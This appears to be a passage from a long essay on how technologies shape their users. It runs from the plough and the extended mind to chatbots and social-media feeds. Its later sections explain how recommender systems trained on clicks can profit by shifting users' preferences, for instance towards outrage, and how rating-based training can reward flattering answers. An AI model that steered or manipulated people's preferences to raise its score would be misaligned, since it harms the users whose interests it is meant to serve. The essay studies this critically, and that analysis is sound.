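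This method works only if the crops affect women's employment solely through the plough, and the study's figures cast doubt on that. Land suited to sorghum and millet barely predicts whether people adopted the plough but strongly predicts that more women work outside the home today, so something other than the plough must explain the link. The results for women's employment also fail the Hansen test, a standard statistical check for this problem, though the results for firm ownership and seats in parliament pass.

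Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants, who grow up under the same laws and in the same job market but have different family origins. American women whose fathers came from countries with a full plough heritage were 4.4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose fathers came from countries with none. The gap was 6.2 points when both parents came from the same country. In Europe, children of immigrants with a plough heritage were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men have more right than women to scarce jobs. The economists infer that beliefs handed down in families account for roughly 35 to 50% of the plough's total effect on women's employment.

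This is good evidence that people keep the beliefs when they move, and that the beliefs do not depend only on local laws and employers. It is weaker evidence that the plough created them, since parents would hand down beliefs older than the plough in the same way.

The results also shrink in comparisons within countries. In the World Values Survey, the link with women's employment disappears when districts of the same country are compared, though the link with attitudes remains. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to having to guess people's ancestry from where they live. Censuses from eight countries, which recorded ethnic group, showed an average gap of 4 points. But Mongolia, where herding mattered more than crops, showed no clear gap, and neither did the Philippines, where they could not explain the result.

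Beliefs that affect employment, business and politics, and that survive in children born on another continent, come close to being values, while an opinion about scarce jobs is only an attitude. The plough probably changed these beliefs, but the crop evidence is too weak for anyone to be certain. Nobody can say how much the plough changed them.

### Lee's coevolution thesis

Nobody designed the plough to affect women's employment. Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers have less control over technology in general than people suppose. In *The Coevolution* (2020), he argues that digital technology and human beings evolve in response to each other.

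Lee summarises the book in Rorotoko's *The Coevolution*, beginning with a remark by the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Every boat is a copy of another, and a badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Alain concluded that the sea fashions the boats, because it determines which ones survive. Lee calls designers "agents of mutation" and suggests that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook. The site changes its users and designers, who then change the site.

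Darwin's theory needs variation, inheritance and selection, and technology has something like each. Builders and programmers create variation when they alter a design, and inheritance when they copy a hull or reuse old code. In Alain's example the sea selects the designs, while in Lee's the users do, because a program's success depends less on its technical quality than on whether it spreads.

There is some evidence that selection of this kind happens. In 2008 Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich compared features of Polynesian canoes and found that those affecting performance at sea had changed more slowly than decoration. This is what one would expect if canoes with altered hulls were more likely to be lost at sea, while changes to the paint made no difference to a canoe's survival.

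Technological change differs from biological evolution in several ways. Genetic mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, but a boatbuilder changes the hull because he expects the change to help. He can also reject a bad design on paper before building it. Animal species that separated long ago can't merge again, whereas an engineer can put a camera, a telephone and a map into one device, or revive a design that nobody has built for a century. Lee himself points out that software can be copied perfectly and sent at the speed of light, and that machines reproduce mostly with human help.

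Alain's boats also illustrate only half of Lee's thesis, because the sea selects boats without being changed by them. Coevolution requires the users to change too, and they seldom do so by natural selection. If cooking shrank human teeth, it did so because some people left more descendants than others, whereas Facebook's users changed because they learnt new habits. "Coevolution" may therefore literally describe what happened with stone tools and fire, but it is a metaphor for most of what has happened since.

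The metaphor is still useful, because it explains how a technology can develop in a direction that nobody chose. Lee goes further and proposes viewing digital technology as a new form of life, though he adds that this would not give machines rights or agency. His claim that machines and people shape each other does not depend on this proposal, since tools would have the same influence even if nobody considered them alive.

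### How far societies choose their tools

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup led to feudalism because it let warriors on horseback fight with a lance at full gallop, and these warriors were so expensive to equip that rulers gave them land. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied the next year that other peoples had the stirrup and did not become feudal.

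Sociologists and historians have since collected many cases of users reshaping a technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that the bicycle took its modern form through a contest between groups of users. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was dangerous, while many women and older men wanted a safer one. Ronald Kline and Pinch later described how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up their cars and ran washing machines and grinders from the back wheels. Amish communities go further and decide together whether to accept a device at all. Some allow a telephone in a shared hut but not in the house, where they think it would disturb family life.

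The plough study fits this view, because a society can revise what it inherited from its tools. Ancestral plough use accounts for only about 6% of the differences between countries in women's employment. Communist governments deliberately brought women into paid work. In the United States, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970, although their ancestors' farming methods had not changed.

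Yet the Amish can choose because they decide as a group and before a device spreads. A girl born in a village that had ploughed for a thousand years made no such decision. The critics of determinism are right that societies could have used their tools differently, but this does not mean any one person could have, or that the people who adopted a tool foresaw what it would do.

Over generations, the plough probably changed what farmers' descendants expected of their daughters. A defender of the instrument view can reply to the plough study that the plough changed no individual farmer's goals, and she may well be right, since a farmer wanted grain both before and after he bought one. But that reply is limited, because a tool can leave every farmer's goals unchanged in every season and still change the goals of their society over time. This could happen even though a plough, like a mechanical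 clock, has no goals of its own.

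## Where human and machine thinking are joined

Companies train language models on human writing and adjust them to human judgements, whereas the plough contained nothing that farmers had written or said. People then use the models to write, decide and learn. Because people and models depend on each other in this way, it is harder than with the plough to say where the person's thinking stops and the tool begins. The instrument view needs that boundary, since it holds that the goals belong to the person and the computation to the tool.

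### What machines take from people

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that language models are a way for people to learn from other people. It compares these models to writing, print and internet search, which also give people access to what others have found out. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, explains that culture always passes from one mind to another through something external, such as speech or a diagram, and that a cultural technology changes how that happens. He considers language models a new form of information retrieval more than a kind of mind.

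The models also resemble markets and bureaucracies, so Farrell and colleagues group all three as social technologies. A price compresses what many buyers and sellers know and want into one number, which a buyer can act on without understanding how the product is made. Government statistics similarly summarise a population. Both leave out most of the detail, as does a language model, which summarises an enormous body of text and lets people rearrange it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

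People contribute more than the training text. Tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers, and users put their own knowledge into their prompts. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the raters. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a model creates a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text, while users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine. The relation is strange because the writers don't know who is using their words.

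Experiments suggest that language models depend on human text, but not entirely. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model, trained a second one on text the first had written, and repeated the process. The later models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers could avoid this collapse by keeping the original human text and adding the machine's text to it. Some other AI systems don't need human examples. AlphaGo learnt from human games before it played against itself, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go. It beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

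Farrell and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to regard large models as intelligent agents. On their account, an agent can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Large models sample and generate text without any conception of truth, which is why they make things up. More data and computing power would not turn them into agents. People mistake them for agents partly because large impersonal systems are hard to think about, and people have long talked about markets and states as if they had intentions. But Farrell and colleagues allow that some future machine could be an agent, since human brains already are.

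The human origin of the text is weak evidence against AI being an agent, because children also learn their language and most of their early opinions from other people and still become agents. The argument therefore depends on the missing abilities, and it was more convincing about the chatbots of early 2025 than it is about AI agents. An AI agent adjusts its commands based on the results of earlier ones, so in a limited sense it does act on something outside itself and respond to evidence, though it is much less clear whether it ever designs a new goal.

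Farrell and colleagues' account does not support the instrument view, even if they are right about agency. They say that prices, election results and official statistics also shape what people know and decide. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. A cultural technology is therefore like the mechanical clock, which changed its users without having goals. Farrell and colleagues also worry that large models will make culture more uniform, because the models are most accurate about situations common in their training text. They think designers could instead use the models to bring out cultural variety.

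### Licklider's partnership

People planned to think with computers long before suitable computers existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modeled the partnership between people and computers on the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, whose larva lives and feeds inside the tree's flowers. Earlier machines, by contrast, had only extended a person's arm or eye, he wrote.

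In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist, recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating, or telling an assistant how to plot a graph. Once, to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he spent hours converting their measurements to a common form, then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but he proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

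Licklider also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work it would take. This observation fits the division of labour less well. If he was right, a computer that did the clerical work would change which problems he took up, even though he alone set the goals. Ultrasound scans likewise gave expectant parents a new decision to make.

Licklider wanted computers to have this kind of influence, hoping they would help people formulate problems as well as solve them. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes how this can happen with a chatbot. A student may set the goal and write the prompt, but the answer may lead her to reframe the problem or ask a different question. If it does, her final goal is partly a product of the tool, which contradicts the instrument view. This is true even though a good book can have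 the same effect and the student decides whether to change the question.

Licklider also expected people to change how they instruct computers. In 1960 programmers had to specify every step, whereas people usually give each other goals. He wrote that nobody sets out from Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. Users now give chatbots goals too, and when they state only the goal, the system chooses more of the steps. In a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified about 49% of messages as requests for information or advice and about 40% as requests to produce something, such as a draft.

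Licklider did not think the partnership between people and computers would last. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years" and machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little military thinking on their own before 1980, but Licklider said the period of partnership might last 10 years or 500. He had also seen large control systems in which people extended the machine, mainly doing whatever engineers had failed to automate. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* takes this idea further and asks whether people online could form part of a machine's thinking.

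### Otto's notebook

Licklider's person and computer are two partners, but according to the extended mind thesis, some external objects are parts of a person's thinking, not just aids to it. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players take about a second to imagine a shape turned 90 degrees, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, so they use the button to find out where the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

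They apply this principle to memory with the story of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains the claim that both already had a standing belief about the museum's location, Inga before she called it to mind and Otto before he opened the notebook.

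Clark and Chalmers do not think that every object someone consults becomes part of their mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

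They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without noticing.

If the argument is right, Otto's notebook isn't a tool like a hammer, because it is part of his mind, just as Inga's memory is part of hers. This holds whether or not the notebook influences him or has agency. Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On their view, someone who altered Otto's notebook would be altering his beliefs.

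The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to the mind does not make a thing part of it. They call inferring otherwise the "coupling-constitution fallacy." The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, bends in response to room temperature, but the bending doesn't spread into the room. By the reasoning they reject, a pencil coupled to a mathematician would think that 2 + 2 = 4. They also argue that thinking requires states with meaning of their own, whereas the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention.

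Clark replies that nobody believes the notebook thinks by itself, any more than a single neuron does, and that what matters is whether Otto and the notebook together function as a memory. This answers the joke about the pencil well, but it leaves open how closely the combined system has to resemble a memory. In 2004 the philosopher Robert Rupert pointed out that people find it harder to learn new word pairs when they have already learnt different pairs with the same words, whereas earlier entries in a notebook don't make new ones harder to record. Defenders of the rival view, embedded cognition, accept that people rely heavily on their surroundings but, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, deny that any of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind.

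For the instrument view, Otto's reliance on his notebook matters more than whether the notebook is part of his mind. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that it isn't, he still can't put it down and carry on as before.

### From the notebook to a chatbot

Some chatbot users meet the condition of constancy, because they carry the chatbot on their phones and consult it before most decisions. But Otto owns his notebook, and its contents stay the same until he changes them, whereas a chatbot's provider can change the chatbot overnight. If a chatbot can be part of someone's mind, the provider can alter that mind with an update. When OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

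Getting an answer from a chatbot is at least as easy as finding a page in Otto's notebook. But the chatbot's answer may change from one time to the next, because it depends partly on chance and partly on the user's wording, while Otto's entry for the museum stays the same.

The comparison with Otto's notebook is most awkward when it comes to automatic acceptance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept a language model's output, and that doing so is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. Someone who uses the model well therefore consults it without making it part of their mind. Believing everything it produces is closer to how Otto uses his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic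 trust. Unlike a notebook, such systems can adapt, which brings its own risks. The ability they extend may weaken, and someone could use them to manipulate the person who depends on them.

Clark responded to worries of this kind in a 2025 article, "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He argues that people have always thought with the help of tools, and compares current fears with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He also thinks users need what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, which means learning when to trust a system and when to question it. This advice is sensible, but following it makes the chatbot less like a memory. The more carefully someone checks its answers, the more the exchange resembles asking a colleague, and few people would call a colleague part of their mind.

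A chatbot fails the condition of past acceptance more clearly, because it composes new answers. Otto chose to write down the museum's address, but a user who asks a chatbot about the museum has never seen the sentence it produces. In the Philosophy Now short story *The Notebook*, Otto's nephew gives him a laptop with a program for searching his old notes. The program still returns only what Otto once accepted, whereas a chatbot that wrote new advice from those notes would tell him things he had never accepted.

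Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a system of roughly this kind, called Digital Andy, from 58 of Clark's own publications. They split the text into passages and converted each into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. A language model then writes the answer, with no change to its parameters. Smart and colleagues concluded that this store of text does not extend the machine's own thinking. So even Clark, the extended mind's leading defender, does not think that a regular connection to an outside memory is enough to extend thinking.

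Chatbots also help decide what a person means to say, which Clark and Chalmers did not need to consider in 1998. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for processes between creating something by one's own intention and extending one's mind into an object. Suppose a woman starts an email declining an invitation, and the program suggests a friendly line about meeting next month. She had not planned to meet, but she keeps the line because it seems polite, and she now has to arrange a meeting that the program suggested and she approved.

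Noller (2024) argues in *Extended human agency* that human and machine thinking are joined more in action than in memory. He rejects both the view that AI is just a tool and the view that it is like a human being. The training text carries the purposes of the people who wrote it, and their writing becomes part of the machine that others use to act. His account describes well how humans and AI depend on each other. But if the purposes all come from people, most come from people other than the user, and the user may not share them.

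### Go, colonoscopy and everyday speech

These arguments are about how people and machines could be joined. Three studies have measured whether AI changed what people do when they are not using it. The studies differ in what they can show about cause and effect.

In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program much stronger than any human to rate each move, comparing the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

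The study compares professional players before and after the programs became available, with no comparison group that lacked access to them. But it covers more than six decades before AlphaGo, so a coincidence is unlikely. The measure favours players who copy the program, though copying a much stronger player is also a good way to win. In another study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early part of the game, and that younger players improved more. Openings are the easiest part to prepare with software, and young players were presumably quicker to adopt it, so both findings fit the idea that studying with AI caused the change.

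The leading programs that Go professionals studied, such as Leela Zero and KataGo, had learnt by playing against themselves. They therefore found new ways to play, rather than summarising human culture as Farrell and colleagues say language models do. Professionals adopted these new ways to play, but their goal was still to win.

Doctors who used AI while they worked may have become worse at working without it. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

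The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and did not include similar centres without AI for comparison, so the drop might have happened anyway. The total number of examinations, with and without the software, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes a loss of skill within three months surprising, and the study provides little evidence about beginners.

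If the software did cause the drop, the way people used it may explain the contrast with Go. Professional Go players study with a program but have to compete without it, while the doctors had the software's help as they worked and may have come to search the screen less carefully. The doctors' case is relevant to whether a user can stop using a tool and carry on as before. It isn't evidence that their goals changed, since they presumably wanted to find adenomas as much as ever.

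Language models may also be changing how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". They then searched about 740,000 hours of recordings, from some 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that speakers began to use such words more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they used comparison words that had followed similar trends before its release. This allows for trends already under way, so it is stronger evidence than a rise alone.

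It does not show that the people who used ChatGPT were the ones who changed. Some speakers may have read out scripts written or edited by ChatGPT, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues or articles. In a 2025 study, Bryce Anderson and colleagues avoided the problem of scripts by analysing 22 million words from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They found a moderate increase in the use of words associated with AI and no consistent change in the use of their synonyms, but they left open whether AI was the cause. Some of the words may already have been becoming more popular, and the models could have learnt them from people for that reason.

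A preference for "delve" is a habit, not a value, but Yakura and colleagues consider it important because future models will learn from the speech and writing of people whom earlier models influenced, which would create a feedback loop. This loop is slow for language models. Farrell and Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observe that developers update the largest ones only at long intervals because training is so expensive, whereas the models that select posts and advertisements on social media are much cheaper and can change far more quickly.

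## How systems that learn from users can change what users want

Recommender systems choose which posts, products, songs or routes to show each person. Unlike a plough or a clock, they keep changing in response to the people who use them. If they also change what those people want, a company can't tell whether its system serves its users just by checking that they like what it shows them.

### The feedback loop, step by step

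Suppose Ana, the nurse with the job offer in another city, reads the news on an app every morning. The app shows her ten headlines, she taps two, and it records which ones she tapped and which she ignored. The company then retrains its model on these records and those of millions of other readers, so that it better predicts how likely each reader is to tap a headline. The next morning the app ranks new headlines by that prediction. But the two articles Ana read may have left her with a new interest or worry, so the app may now be choosing for a slightly different reader. Her next taps then go into the next round of training.

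*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025) calls this a feedback loop and, like Edward Lee, describes the wider process as coevolution. It accepts that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always influenced people's choices, but argues that recommenders magnify five features of that influence. Recommenders are present on almost every online platform, persuade better because they tailor suggestions to the individual, and leave a record of each suggestion and what the person did next. Companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of possible interactions between users and products is enormous. The record is perhaps the clearest difference from older tools, since a clockmaker had no such record of what each customer did.

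A feedback loop can also distort a system's data without changing anyone. Danielle Ensign and colleagues simulated a program that sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers discover more crime where there are more officers, so the new records led the program to send them back to the same districts. The pattern of recorded crime became quite unlike the historical one, even though the residents were not committing more crime. Similarly, if Ana's app shows her mostly stories about crime, most of her taps will be on stories about crime, even if she would have liked to read something else. Her taps alone aren't enough to tell whether her interests have narrowed or the app is just offering her less variety.

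Researchers have mostly used mathematical models to study how users' interests narrow. In a model by Ray Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that predicts users' choices perfectly makes their interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness and a growing pool of items slow this down. But the model assumes that people's interests respond to what they see, so it can't show how often interests narrow in practice.

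To observe the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to know what a system recommended in each round, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the platforms own most of these data and rarely publish them. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that studies often contradict each other because they use different data and methods. Another problem is that people in an experiment's treatment group interact with people in its control group. If Ana's app sends her alarming stories and she forwards them to her sister in the control group, the experiment also changes what her sister reads.

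### Why it can pay to change the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score. It can predict better, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. Inflammatory stories on a news site may drive moderate readers away and give the remaining readers more of a taste for such stories. Both changes make clicks easier to predict, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

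As a made-up example, suppose the app can send Ana either varied articles, which get an average of 0.4 clicks a week, or articles that provoke outrage. She doesn't much like the outrage articles at first, so they get only 0.3 clicks in the first week. But her taste for them grows, and they get 0.1 more clicks each week until they reach 0.8 a week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 10 |
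|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied articles, clicks that week** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Outrage, clicks that week** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Varied articles, total so far** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| **Outrage, total so far** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

Over one week varied articles win. The totals are level after three weeks, and over ten weeks outrage wins by 6.5 clicks to 4.0. Now suppose the company tries many ways of choosing articles on many readers and keeps whichever earns the most clicks in ten weeks. It will end up with a system that feeds people outrage. The system needs no intention to change Ana and no idea that she has changed, because selection by results is enough. (Whether such a system counts as an agent is a separate question.)

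Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when changing the user would raise the system's score but the training method gives the system no way to learn this. At the start of Ana's ten weeks, a system that learns only from each week's clicks has a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues showed that engineers can accidentally reveal such an incentive to a system. In their simulated news service, showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in that topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. One group of recommenders learnt in the ordinary way. In the other group, twenty ran side by side, and every ten steps the researchers replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth.

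This second method, population-based training, made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Recommenders in both groups were trained for accuracy, and only the training method differed. Because users were bound to change in the simulation, the experiment shows how a training method can increase the change, not that real readers behave this way. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems may not cause this harm.

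Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy. They moved each recommender to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

An alternative is to score a system only on short-term results, but such a system can still choose outrage if a user's tastes change. In the example, a system scored weekly chooses varied articles in the first week. But suppose a political scandal fills the app with outrage for two weeks and Ana acquires some taste for it. In the third week, outrage earns 0.5 clicks and varied articles earn 0.4, so this system now chooses outrage too.

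Short-term scores can also create problems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system with a short-term score will choose clickbait, but one with a long-term score can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored scoring its recommendations over longer periods.

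With long-term scores, however, the incentive to change Ana's preferences is hard to avoid. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score after the change than before it, then over a long enough period every policy with the highest total score changes the person's preferences. The same reasoning applies to Ana, whose long-run averages are 0.8 after the change and 0.4 before it.

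### Whose preferences should count

At the start, Ana would have condemned the plan to make her an angrier reader. Ten weeks later, she may approve of it and say the app has helped her see what she had missed. People who hold the instrument view judge a tool by how well it serves its user's goals, but here their judgment would depend on whether they asked Ana before or after those ten weeks.

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. In standard reinforcement learning, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′*, and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Their model adds *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change *θ* as well as *s*, and the reward becomes *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*,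 *a*, *s′*), so the same person may score the same event differently at different times. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every *θ* the person could reach.

Ana's case becomes ambiguous as soon as one treats clicks as a measure of her preferences:

- By the preferences she has in each week, outrage wins by 6.5 to 4.0.
- By her first preferences, outrage is worth 0.3 every week, so varied articles win by 4.0 to 3.0.
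- By the preferences she ends up with, outrage is worth 0.8 every week and wins by 8.0 to 4.0, if varied articles are still worth 0.4 to her.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and found a cost to each.

| **Rule** | **Preferences that count** | **Cost** |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
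| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
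| Myopic | Those of the present moment, with no regard to the future | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous benefit | All the sets the person could reach, each of which must rate the system no worse than its absence | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

The initial rule seems closest to the instrument view, since it has the system serve the goals the user started with. But if a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking, the rule tells it to encourage that thinking, even if he would soon have come to question it. Following the rule can also change people's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that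 follows his initial preferences will make him a poet, and he will then wish he weren't one.

The rule that judges by final preferences resembles the way developers train chatbots on human ratings, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled her, it has already influenced her by the time she rates it. The unambiguous-benefit rule rejects approval gained this way. Suppose Ana would read varied articles if the app did nothing. Her first preferences rate outrage below those articles, so the rule forbids showing it to her even though her later preferences would approve. But the rule would also forbid much else, because people often come to value things they would at first have refused.

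This difficulty arises because the mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. If the app had sent Ana opera recordings instead of outrage, the same figures could describe how she learnt to love opera. Carroll and colleagues recognise that changing the story behind an example can change most people's verdict, even when the formal model stays the same. They also note that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people. Their model can't directly express what people want their own preferences to be. Ana might want to become someone who likes opera but not someone who likes outrage, and this may be the most natural way to tell the two cases apart.

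Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule is correct in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change. People do manage this, but a system that learns from users can choose among thousands of ways to help based on how often each one makes people come back, which a friend doesn't do.

### Experiments on social media feeds

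The ten-week example shows that a system could gain by changing its users. The largest experiments on social media feeds at first found no sign that feeds do change people. During the 2020 election in the United States, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' feeds with a simple list of the newest posts. According to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

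The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that political attitudes also did not change in two other experiments from the same collaboration, one that reduced what people saw from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts. These results are evidence against the idea that a feed maintains its users' opinions from day to day. They are weaker evidence on whether the feed helped form those opinions, because most participants had used the algorithmic feed for years.

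Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) describes experiments that did not need the platform's cooperation. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

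Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with roughly three years of rising hostility between American parties. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but this effect did not appear in the survey afterwards. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so the results don't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

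The experiment gives only limited support to the ten-week example. In the example, outrage wins because it eventually earns more clicks, but hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts also didn't significantly change how often they shared or liked posts, or how long they stayed. Hostile posts may therefore spread mainly because political posts in general get more engagement than other posts. But a one-week experiment is too short to detect a taste that grows over several weeks.

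*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, run in 2023, that tested X's own algorithm. X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on.

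Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches the result on Facebook and Instagram.

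Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from about 27% of posts to 11%. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off would therefore still see posts from accounts it had led them to follow.

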